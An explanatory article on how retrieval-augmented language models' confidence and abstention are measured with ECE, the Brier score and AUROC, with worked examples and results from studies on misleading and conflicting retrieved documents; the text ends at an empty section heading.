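# Calibration and abstention in retrieval-augmented language models when the evidence is imperfect: what ECE, the Brier score and AUROC measure

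## What do calibration and abstention mean for a model that answers from retrieved documents?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages that a language model then uses to answer a question. The passages let the model answer questions about topics its training data didn't cover. They can also be irrelevant, contain errors or contradict one another, and the model may still produce a fluent answer.

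A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. It abstains when it declines to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one gives low confidence to its wrong answers, its users can tell which answers to check, but if the other gives every answer the same confidence, its users can't tell the wrong answers from the correct ones.

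### From question to decision

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "When does the 2022 Olympic Winter Games end?", to which the correct answer is 20 February.

The question, or query, first goes to a retriever, a search program that scores the passages in a collection against the query and returns the k best, known as the top-k passages. Some retrievers, such as the commonly used BM25, score a passage by the words it shares with the query. Others, such as Contriever, turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Neither BM25 nor Contriever checks whether a passage is true. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran both over Wikipedia and kept three passages per question.

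Software then combines the question, the passages and some instructions into one text, the prompt. From the prompt the model generates an answer, say "20 February". The system attaches a confidence to it, a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the probability that the answer is correct. It then shows the answer or abstains. If q is the query, D the collection, R the retriever and f the model, Liu and colleagues write the chain up to the last step as:

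(answer, confidence) = f(q, R(q, D))

Experiments compare each answer with a known correct one, which a deployed system cannot do. Liu and colleagues put both answers into a standard form, then count the model's answer as correct if it contains the reference answer as a continuous run of text. A reply that gives two dates, one of them right, would pass that test. Marking errors like this carry over into any calibration figure.

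### Kinds of imperfect evidence

Researchers sort passages by how they relate to the correct answer. In the table below, the gold and topical passages follow an example from Zhou and colleagues, and the rest are invented for illustration.

| Kind of evidence | Example for the Olympics question |
|---|---|
| Gold passage: supports the correct answer | "The closing ceremony took place in Beijing on 20 February 2022." |
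| Topical passage: right subject, no answer | "The monobob, a bobsleigh event for one person, made its debut at the Beijing Games." |
| Irrelevant passage: no bearing on the question | "Sourdough rises more slowly than bread made with baker's yeast." |
| Misleading passage: supports a wrong answer | "The Beijing Games closed on 27 February 2022." |
| Conflicting evidence: passages that support different answers | The 20 February passage and the 27 February passage in one prompt |

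Papers use different names for these kinds of passage. Liu and colleagues call topical passages "relevant" and misleading ones "counterfactual". They also divide topical passages by what the passages share with the question. A passage may cover the right subject but lack the fact needed (a passage on the monobob), give the right kind of fact about a different subject (the closing date of the 2018 Games), or offer only general background (a history of the Winter Olympics).

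Conflict is a property of the whole prompt, since no passage conflicts on its own. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the question is about the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons*. The gold passage gives Rigel VII, and two misleading ones give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered Omicron Persei 8 with a stated confidence of 80%. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) uses health questions and ordinary web pages. For a question about vaping, one page warns of a lung disease and the other calls vaping harmless.

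An evidence condition fixes which kinds of passage the model receives. Han and colleagues use five: no document, the correct one alone, the incorrect one alone, and both together in each order. This lets them trace a change in confidence to a change in the evidence, but it makes the test somewhat less realistic. Liu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write their unhelpful passages, and they acknowledge that real search errors often fit the categories less neatly.

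### Where the confidence comes from

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these **token probabilities** are the most direct source of confidence. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. If "20" has probability 0.9 and "February" then has 0.8, the answer has 0.72. Long answers score low because more probabilities are multiplied, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which here gives about 0.85. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "20 February" and "February 20th", also split its probability. Han and colleagues avoid this by allowing only YES and NO. They rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1 and use the larger as the confidence, which is therefore never below 0.5.

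A second method is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model an answer it had proposed and measured the probability it gave to that answer being true, which they called **P(True)**. Liu and colleagues compute P(True) as the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" a probability of 0.2, P(True) is 0.75, whichever word the model then prints.

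**Agreement among repeated samples** is a confidence measure that needs only the text of the answers. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Zhou and colleagues draw 16 answers and take the most frequent one. If 12 of the 16 are "20 February", the confidence is 12/16, or 0.75. A variant subtracts the runner-up's share, so three answers of "14 February" would lower the confidence to 9/16, or about 0.56. The method multiplies the computation needed for each question, and someone must decide when two differently worded answers count as the same. In a RAG system, all 16 samples also come from the same passages, so a misleading passage can lead them all to the same wrong date.

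The last source is **verbal confidence**, a number that the model writes in its output. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) prompts the model for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain") and divides it by 100. Verbal confidence and P(True) can use almost the same prompt. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), both methods prompt the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1, but verbal confidence is the digit the model outputs, while P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the digit 1.

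Token probabilities and P(True) are "white-box" methods, because they need numbers from inside the model. Anyone who runs an open model has these numbers, but users of a closed model depend on what the vendor returns. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that vendors now return less than they used to. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step. GPT-5 returns none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and no Claude model has ever returned them. Sample agreement and verbal confidence are "black-box" methods, which work with any model that returns text.

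Han and colleagues read token probabilities from six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues studied verbal confidence, but they also used only open models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, because they wanted to retrain them. A result for one source of confidence may not hold for another because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbal confidence, or the reverse.

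### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a model's confidence scores. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often the model is correct, so that about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

A model can be calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, its confidence matches its accuracy, but the scores don't help identify which answers are wrong.

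A model can also discriminate between correct and wrong answers without being calibrated. If it gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, a cut-off at 0.97 separates them perfectly, but the answers given 95% confidence are never right.

Calibration and discrimination can only be judged over a set of answers. The Olympics question alone can't show whether 0.7 was the proper confidence, because that answer is either right or wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, AUROC measures discrimination, and the Brier score is affected by both. Kadavath and colleagues describe AUROC as "indifferent to calibration", so a high AUROC doesn't mean that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

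### Two forms of abstention

A model can abstain in its own words, most plainly by saying "I don't know". The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusal to answer and treats it as a spectrum. A reply that declines the question but then offers a guess counts as partial abstention. The abstention rates researchers report therefore depend on which replies they count. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests of this behaviour, uses a second language model to classify the replies. That model is instructed to count "I am not sure" and objections to the question as abstention, but not a direct answer without enough caveats.

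In the other form, the model always produces an answer, and a rule outside the model withholds it if the confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold may depend on the penalty for errors. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four and abstention scores zero, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 0.8. This rule needs calibrated confidence. Han and colleagues instead rank the questions by confidence and answer a fixed share of them, such as the top 75%, which requires only a good ranking. That share is the system's coverage, and its accuracy on the questions it answers is its selective accuracy.

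A model's stated confidence and its choice to answer or abstain can disagree about the same question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, let them choose whether to answer, and asked for their confidence. The models hardly changed their choices as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's choices matched the threshold rule, which is to answer only when confidence is high enough given the penalty, just 19% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more. Applying the rule to the model's own stated confidence raised its average score, scaled by the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero. That is a large gain, but a system that declined every question would also score zero.

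In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer and rate their confidence, then asked them whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, verbal confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. This finding and the previous one are compatible if a model tends to abstain on the answers it rates lowest but does not move its cut-off when errors have worse consequences. The two experiments show that the two forms can diverge, but neither supplied retrieved documents, so they do not show how often this happens in RAG.

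Either form can also reject a good answer, which is needless abstention. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the monobob passage lacks the closing date, and the model replies "I don't know" even though it could have given the date from its own weights, the numbers fixed in training.

### What retrieval changes

Without documents, the chance of a correct answer depends on the question and on the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights alone. Retrieval adds a second source, and either source may be enough to answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues sort questions into four groups, according to whether the model has the answer in its weights and whether the passages supply it. Abstention is clearly right only when both lack the answer. In their example, a model is asked who won the 2022 Citrus Bowl, an American college football game. The model does not have the result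 in its weights, and the passage it receives is about a different game.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, turn this into a definition. They call the evidence available at a given moment the evidence state, and measure its sufficiency as the share of correct answers when the model answers the same question from it repeatedly. Sufficiency then depends on the model as well as the text. A passage that gives only the opening date and the length of the Games may be enough only for a model that can do the arithmetic.

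Confidence should therefore change when the documents change. Suppose a model answers the Olympics question correctly 90% of the time with the gold passage, 50% of the time with no passage and 10% of the time with the misleading one. If each condition is equally common, a constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated across the three, since half the answers are right. But it is 0.4 too low with the gold passage and 0.4 too high with the misleading one. Li and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, evidence sensitivity, which means that when new evidence changes the chance of success, confidence should change by the same amount. They note that most work on calibration keeps the evidence for each question fixed, so it cannot test this.

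Early evidence suggested that a model's confidence can change with the documents it receives. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they could answer a question correctly. The training used questions without source material, but the models' predicted chance of success rose when relevant material was added to trivia questions. Misleading passages are a harder case, because nothing in the prompt labels them as wrong. A passage that wrongly gives 27 February can look just like one that correctly gives 20 February, and a model that receives only the wrong one can check it only against its parametric knowledge.

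## How are ECE, the Brier score and AUROC computed, and what does each reward?

All three measures use a confidence for each answer and a mark of 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks already supply both. Each measure computes something different from these numbers, so a model can score well on one and badly on another.

Suppose a RAG system answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are correct. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of them are correct. Its accuracy is 0.6 and its average confidence is 0.75, so it is overconfident.

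### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as a condition that holds at every level of confidence p:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

No test set can check this directly. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and a value such as 0.8137 may turn up only once, on an answer that is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore group answers of similar confidence, usually in ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. For N answers in all, and nₖ answers in bin k with accuracy aₖ and average confidence cₖ:

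ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

In the example, the answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The answers at 0.6 have an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The best possible ECE is 0. The worst is 1, which a model gets if it assigns a confidence of 1 to every answer and is always wrong.

Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it, as both points in the example do.

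*Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) introduced ECE, using ten bins, and maximum calibration error. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.2 in the example. Later papers usually cite the same group's 2015 paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, for both measures.

The original ECE differs slightly from the one in use today. Naeini and colleagues studied binary classifiers and compared the predicted probability of one class with how often that class occurred. If YES is the class of interest, a prediction that gives YES a probability of 0.1 goes into the lowest bin. Guo and colleagues instead used the probability of the class the model chose, so the same prediction counts as a NO answer with confidence 0.9. RAG studies use this second version, which also works for free-text answers.

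### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between an answer's confidence pᵢ and its mark yᵢ:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

| Confidence | Result | Answers | Squared error of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | correct | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | wrong | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | correct | 2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | wrong | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 |

The sums add up to 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225. The single wrong answer at 0.9 contributes more than a third of that, because squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

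*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts such as a 70% chance of rain. The original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a forecast of rain or no rain counts the same error twice and the worst score is 2. The paper's example of ten forecasts scored 0.19, which is 0.095 in the form used today. The paper also sorted 85 rain forecasts into five bands of probability and compared each band with how often it rained, much as ECE does with its bins.

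### AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, and write s⁺ and s⁻ for their confidences. Then:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ × P(s⁺ = s⁻)

The example has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, because four correct answers at 0.9 are each paired with three wrong ones at 0.6. The wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2 pairs. The other 10 pairs are ties, and each counts as half. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24, or about 0.71. Higher is better, with 1 for a perfect ranking and an average of 0.5 for random confidences. If every answer is correct, or every answer is wrong, there are no pairs and AUROC is undefined.

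Some papers, such as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's, omit the second term from the formula. This is harmless when confidences are rarely equal, but here it would give 12/24, or 0.5, making the confidences look useless.

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers with confidence at or above a threshold against the share of wrong answers at or above it, as the threshold is lowered. At a threshold of 0.9, four of the six correct answers and one of the four wrong ones pass. At 0.6, all ten pass. Straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.25, 0.67) to (1, 1) enclose an area of 17/24, the same number as before.

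*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this equality to radiologists, crediting earlier work on signal detection. In its example, one reader rated brain scans of 109 patients on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Comparing each of the 51 abnormal cases with each of the 58 normal ones gave an area of 0.893. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) applied the same measure to a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, which is how RAG studies use it.

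Hanley and McNeil also gave a formula for the standard error, the typical size of the error due to a limited sample. It was 0.032 for the 109 scans, and the same method gives about 0.18 for the ten answers above. The 0.71 therefore illustrates the arithmetic but would be weak evidence about a real system.

In many papers AUC means AUROC, but *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage. That area depends heavily on how many answers are correct. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 answered questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, with an accuracy of 0.177 and an "AUC" of 0.116. An AUROC of 0.116 would mean the ranking was almost completely reversed. But a random ranking would have scored about 0.177 on the paper's curve, so the real ranking was only somewhat worse than random.

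### What misleading passages do to the three numbers

Now suppose the search step returns misleading passages for some of the ten questions. The system's confidences stay the same, but only one of the five answers at 0.9 and two of the five at 0.6 are correct, so accuracy drops from 0.6 to 0.3.

| Measure | Original passages | Misleading passages |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 |
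| Brier score | 0.225 | (0.01 + 3.24 + 0.32 + 1.08)/10 = 0.465 |
| AUROC | 17/24 = 0.71 | (3 + 5)/21 = 8/21 = 0.38 |

ECE rises by 0.3 because accuracy falls by 0.3 while confidence stays the same. AUROC falls because the answers at 0.9 confidence are now right less often than those at 0.6. If two answers at 0.9 and one at 0.6 were correct instead, ECE would still be 0.45, but AUROC would be 13/21, or about 0.62.

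An AUROC below 0.5 means that when a right answer and a wrong answer are picked at random, the wrong one tends to have the higher confidence. A user who checked only the low-confidence answers would be checking the ones more likely to be right. When Han and colleagues gave six small open models health questions with only the incorrect document, AUROC averaged 0.477 and was below 0.5 for four of the models. Accuracy on the most confident quarter of the questions was, on average, 2.1 points lower than on all of them. With AUROC this close to 0.5, confidence seems nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and at most slightly reversed.

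A strongly reversed ranking still contains information. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, prove a limit on how far AUROC can be from 0.5 in either direction. If I is the mutual information between confidence and correctness (how much knowing one tells about the other) and a is the accuracy, then for confidences without ties:

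|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2a(1 − a)) )

A score with an AUROC near 0 carries as much information about which answers are correct as one with an AUROC near 1, but it ranks them in reverse. Srey and colleagues tested open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions. For Gemma-2-9B on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, one score computed from the model's internal states had an AUROC of 0.175. They trained a small network on answers marked right or wrong to convert this score into a probability of being correct. The network reversed the ranking, which raised the AUROC to 0.822.

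Reversing the ranking helps only if it is known to be backwards. In the ten-answer example, swapping the two confidence levels would raise AUROC from 0.38 to 0.62 with the misleading passages but lower it from 0.71 to 0.29 with the original ones. A RAG system usually can't detect whether its passages are misleading.

### Which measures reward stating the true probability?

Brier wanted a score that would not encourage forecasters to engage in "hedging" or "playing the system", where they give a forecast they don't believe because it would score better. A scoring rule is proper if someone who thinks an answer has a probability q of being correct can't improve their expected score by stating any number other than q. It is strictly proper if every other number gives a worse expected score.

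The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose that the true probability is q and the stated confidence is p. With probability q the answer is correct and the squared error is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it is wrong and the squared error is p². The expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the forecaster can reduce only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9, and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

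This result depends on squaring the difference between confidence and mark. If the score were the plain distance between them, stating 0.7 would give an expected score of 0.42, while stating 1 would give 0.30, which is lower and so better. A model would then score best by claiming certainty about any answer more likely to be right than wrong.

ECE is not proper. Suppose five answers each have a true probability of 0.8 of being correct and five others have 0.4. One forecaster states these values, and another states 0.6 for all ten. With a very large number of such answers, both would have an ECE of almost zero, so the first forecaster would gain nothing by separating the good answers from the bad. With only ten answers, the first forecaster has a worse expected ECE, about 0.15 compared with 0.11, because chance affects the share of correct answers more in bins of five than in the second forecaster's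 single bin of ten. The first forecaster does better on the Brier score, with an expected score of 0.20 compared with 0.24.

AUROC doesn't reward true probabilities either. The first forecaster can get their best AUROC by stating 0.8 and 0.4, but 0.99 and 0.98, or any other two numbers in the same order, score equally well. For this reason, Srey and colleagues trained their network on a ranking term combined with a strictly proper one, which ties the output to the probability of being correct.

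Training a model on a proper score doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that neural networks are usually trained this way and are often miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, suggest this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can improve its training score only by becoming more confident, and this overconfidence carries over to new examples. During one stage of training a 110-layer network, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the proper score on those images got worse.

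### Murphy's decomposition

A single Brier score doesn't show whether a model's confidence is at the wrong level or fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided the score into three parts that do:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The formula follows from the identity in the proof above. We group answers by their stated confidence pₖ and write aₖ for the share of answers in group k that are correct. Replacing q with aₖ in the identity gives the group's average squared error, (pₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). The Brier score is the average of these errors over all groups, weighted by each group's share of the answers, so it is also a sum of two terms.

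Reliability is the average of (pₖ − aₖ)². Despite the name, a high value means poor calibration. It uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them, so large gaps count for more.

The average of aₖ(1 − aₖ) is the variation in correctness within the groups, which equals the total variation minus the variation between groups. If a is the overall accuracy, the total variation is a(1 − a), which Murphy called uncertainty. The variation between groups is the average of (aₖ − a)², which he called resolution. Resolution is high when accuracy differs widely between confidence levels, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score.

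| | Original passages | Misleading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025 | 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.265 |
| Resolution | 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Uncertainty | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225 | 0.265 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.465 |

Almost all of the worsening in the Brier score comes from the reliability term, which rises more than tenfold while ECE only triples. The uncertainty term measures how mixed the outcomes are, so it is largest at an accuracy of 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. It therefore falls here even though the system is right half as often. When accuracy differs between evidence conditions, their Brier scores differ partly for reasons unrelated to how good the confidence estimates are.

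Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the reliability and resolution terms as differences between Brier scores. Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy of its group. With the original passages, 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.6 becomes 0.4, which improves the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.20. This improvement of 0.025 is the reliability term. Stating the overall accuracy of 0.6 for every answer would score 0.24, and the difference of 0.04 between that and the recalibrated score is the resolution. With the misleading passages, 0.9 becomes 0.2 and 0.6 becomes 0.4, and the recalibrated score is again 0.20. Stating the overall accuracy of 0.3 for every answer would score 0.21, so the resolution is only 0.01.

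Resolution also differs from AUROC because squaring removes the information about whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. With the misleading passages, resolution is positive even though accuracy is lower at the higher confidence. In a reliability diagram, the two points would form a downward-sloping line.

Separating reliability from resolution matters in practice because poor reliability is easier to repair. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, explain that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. If a model gives the same confidence to its right and wrong answers, no conversion of that number can separate them.

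The values 0.2 and 0.4 above come from the same small sample of ten answers that they are scored on. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* shows that calculations like this overestimate what recalibration could achieve. The three terms add up exactly here because the answers share a few confidence values. Token probabilities usually differ for every answer, so researchers must first bin them, and Siegert notes that the terms then generally leave a remainder.

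### Two degenerate forecasters

The measures can disagree widely, as two extreme forecasters show. The first is calibrated but its confidence doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones, while the second separates them but isn't calibrated. Both answer the ten questions with the original passages and get six right.

The first forecaster gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, which matches its accuracy, so ECE is 0. All 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are tied, so AUROC is 0.5. The second forecaster gives the six correct answers a confidence of 1 and the four wrong ones 0.9. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1, but the wrong answers' confidence of 0.9 makes ECE 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

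| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 if correct, 0.9 if wrong | 0.36 | 1 | 0.324 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.324 |

The constant forecaster has the better Brier score, but recalibrating the second forecaster by replacing 0.9 with 0 would bring its Brier score to 0. If someone has answers marked right or wrong to recalibrate with, the second forecaster's perfect ranking makes it much more useful. If users simply read the number on the screen, it will mislead them about four answers in ten.

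Weather forecasters have long known about the first case. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) remarks that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they needn't contain any information. Language models can come close to this case after recalibration. Srey and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B for its verbal confidence on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Their recalibration reduced ECE from 0.341 to an excellent 0.033, but AUROC stayed at 0.586, so the confidence was still only a little better than chance at picking out the errors.

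Naeini and colleagues found an example of the second case in a test with simulated data. A standard classifier had an AUROC of 1.00, to two decimals, but an ECE of 0.14. Recalibration lowered the ECE to 0.01 and left the ranking intact.

The constant forecaster has to estimate its accuracy in advance. Brier noted the same difficulty in his weather example, where it rained on three of ten occasions but a forecaster would have had to estimate that rate from past records. A forecaster who always said 0.2 instead of 0.3 would have scored only slightly worse, 0.44 instead of 0.42 on his scale. The difference can be larger for a RAG system. A constant confidence of 0.6, learned from the original passages, would have an ECE of 0.3 and a Brier score of 0.30 with the misleading passages.

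## What does each kind of imperfect evidence do to calibration?

Liu and colleagues found that misleading passages damage calibration much more than useless ones, which are topical or irrelevant passages that lack the answer. Calibration generally improves when the prompt also contains a gold passage, and all three controlled studies below support this. Some of their figures appear to contradict each other because the studies differ in design.

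| Study | Open models | Questions | Source of confidence | Replies such as "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Six, 4 to 14 billion parameters | 920 yes/no health questions | Token probabilities of YES and NO | Impossible |
| Liu and colleagues | Four, 7 to 8 billion | 2,550 questions from four sets | Verbal confidence | Wrong under the marking rule |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two, 7 to 8 billion | Short factual questions in English and Chinese | Repeated samples, verbal confidence | Left out of the main comparison |

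### A correct or an incorrect health document

Han and colleagues' experiment, published in May 2026, uses HealthContradict, a set of questions that each come with two web pages, one supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. Assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, had labelled the pages for earlier tests of search engines. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast | AUROC |
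|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.665 |
| Correct only | 0.916 | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect only | 0.425 | 0.456 | 0.474 | 0.239 | 0.477 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 0.825 | 0.084 | 0.134 | 0.140 | 0.754 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 0.714 | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.200 | 0.654 |

The constant forecast gives every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy in that condition, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition.

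The correct document improves all the measures. With the incorrect one, ECE is eight times as high as with the correct one, and the Brier score is about twice that of a constant forecast. The models beat the constant forecast only when the correct document is alone or comes first, and then by less than 0.01.

Replacing the correct document with an incorrect one lowered average confidence by only about 0.054, although it lowered accuracy by 0.491. Adding the incorrect document after the correct one lowered confidence by 0.048, and then removing the correct one lowered it by another 0.006. With the evidence sensitivity that Li and colleagues ask for, confidence would fall as much as accuracy.

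Good parametric knowledge did not protect a model from an incorrect document. Without documents, Qwen3.5-9B had the highest accuracy of the six models (0.872) and the lowest ECE (0.059). With only the incorrect document, its accuracy fell to 0.365 and its ECE rose to 0.435. Meditron3-8B, which has extra medical training, had the lowest ECE in this condition (0.316), but that was still higher than any model's ECE in any other condition (at most 0.260).

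The prompt's wording probably contributed to these results. Han and colleagues told the models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that followed the instruction would give the wrong answer whenever it had only the incorrect document. Asking the models to check the document against what they already knew might have reduced errors. Han and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in two Qwen models so that the first token would be the answer.

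*HealthContradict* is a single set of questions, but *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* found the same pattern on general questions. Correct context raised both accuracy and confidence, while misleading context often led to confident wrong answers. Both studies calculated confidence from the model's output probabilities.

### Conflicting documents and their order

A model can be better calibrated with conflicting documents in the prompt than with none. When the correct document came first, accuracy was the same as with no documents, but ECE was lower (0.084 versus 0.151) and AUROC was higher. Reversing the order of the two documents lowered accuracy by 11.1 points and doubled ECE.

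All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first. The gap ranged from 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which could be chance, to 19.3 points for Phi-4. Swapping the documents changed 11.4% to 25.2% of a model's answers, and 18.6% on average. Since every answer is YES or NO, each change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The averages therefore imply that the models got about 15% of the questions right only when the correct document came first, and about 4% only when it came second.

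A model can change many of its answers with little effect on its accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer on 11.4% of the questions, but its gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Average confidence was only 0.011 lower with the incorrect document first. For Llama-3.1-8B, document order changed a quarter of the answers but had no statistically significant effect on confidence. A user who saw only one order would therefore get little warning that the other might produce a different answer.

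One question in the set is "Can exercise lower cholesterol?", and its reference answer is YES. The correct page explains that regular workouts can raise HDL, a protective form of cholesterol, and lower triglycerides, another fat in the blood. The incorrect page maintains that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol" but strengthens the heart. Qwen3-8B responded as follows:

| Documents | Answer | Confidence |
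|---|---|---|
| None | YES | 1.000 |
| Correct only | YES | 0.997 |
| Incorrect only | NO | 1.000 |
| Correct, then incorrect | YES | 1.000 |
| Incorrect, then correct | NO | 1.000 |

Whichever answer is right, one of the last two has a squared error of almost 0 and the other has one of almost 1, so they average about 0.5. A confidence of 0.5 in both orders would have given an average of 0.25.

The example also shows how coarse the labels can be. The two pages hardly contradict each other, because raising HDL and lowering triglycerides is not the same as lowering cholesterol directly. A good written answer would explain the distinction, but the test allows only YES or NO.

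Han and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a second document. Adding the incorrect document to the correct one lowered average confidence by 0.048 or 0.060, depending on the order, while accuracy fell by 0.091 or 0.202. Adding the correct document to the incorrect one raised accuracy by 0.400 or 0.289 but changed confidence by only 0.006 in either direction. They conclude that confidence often depends on which document dominates the answer rather than on whether the documents disagree.

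### Calibration with ordinary search results

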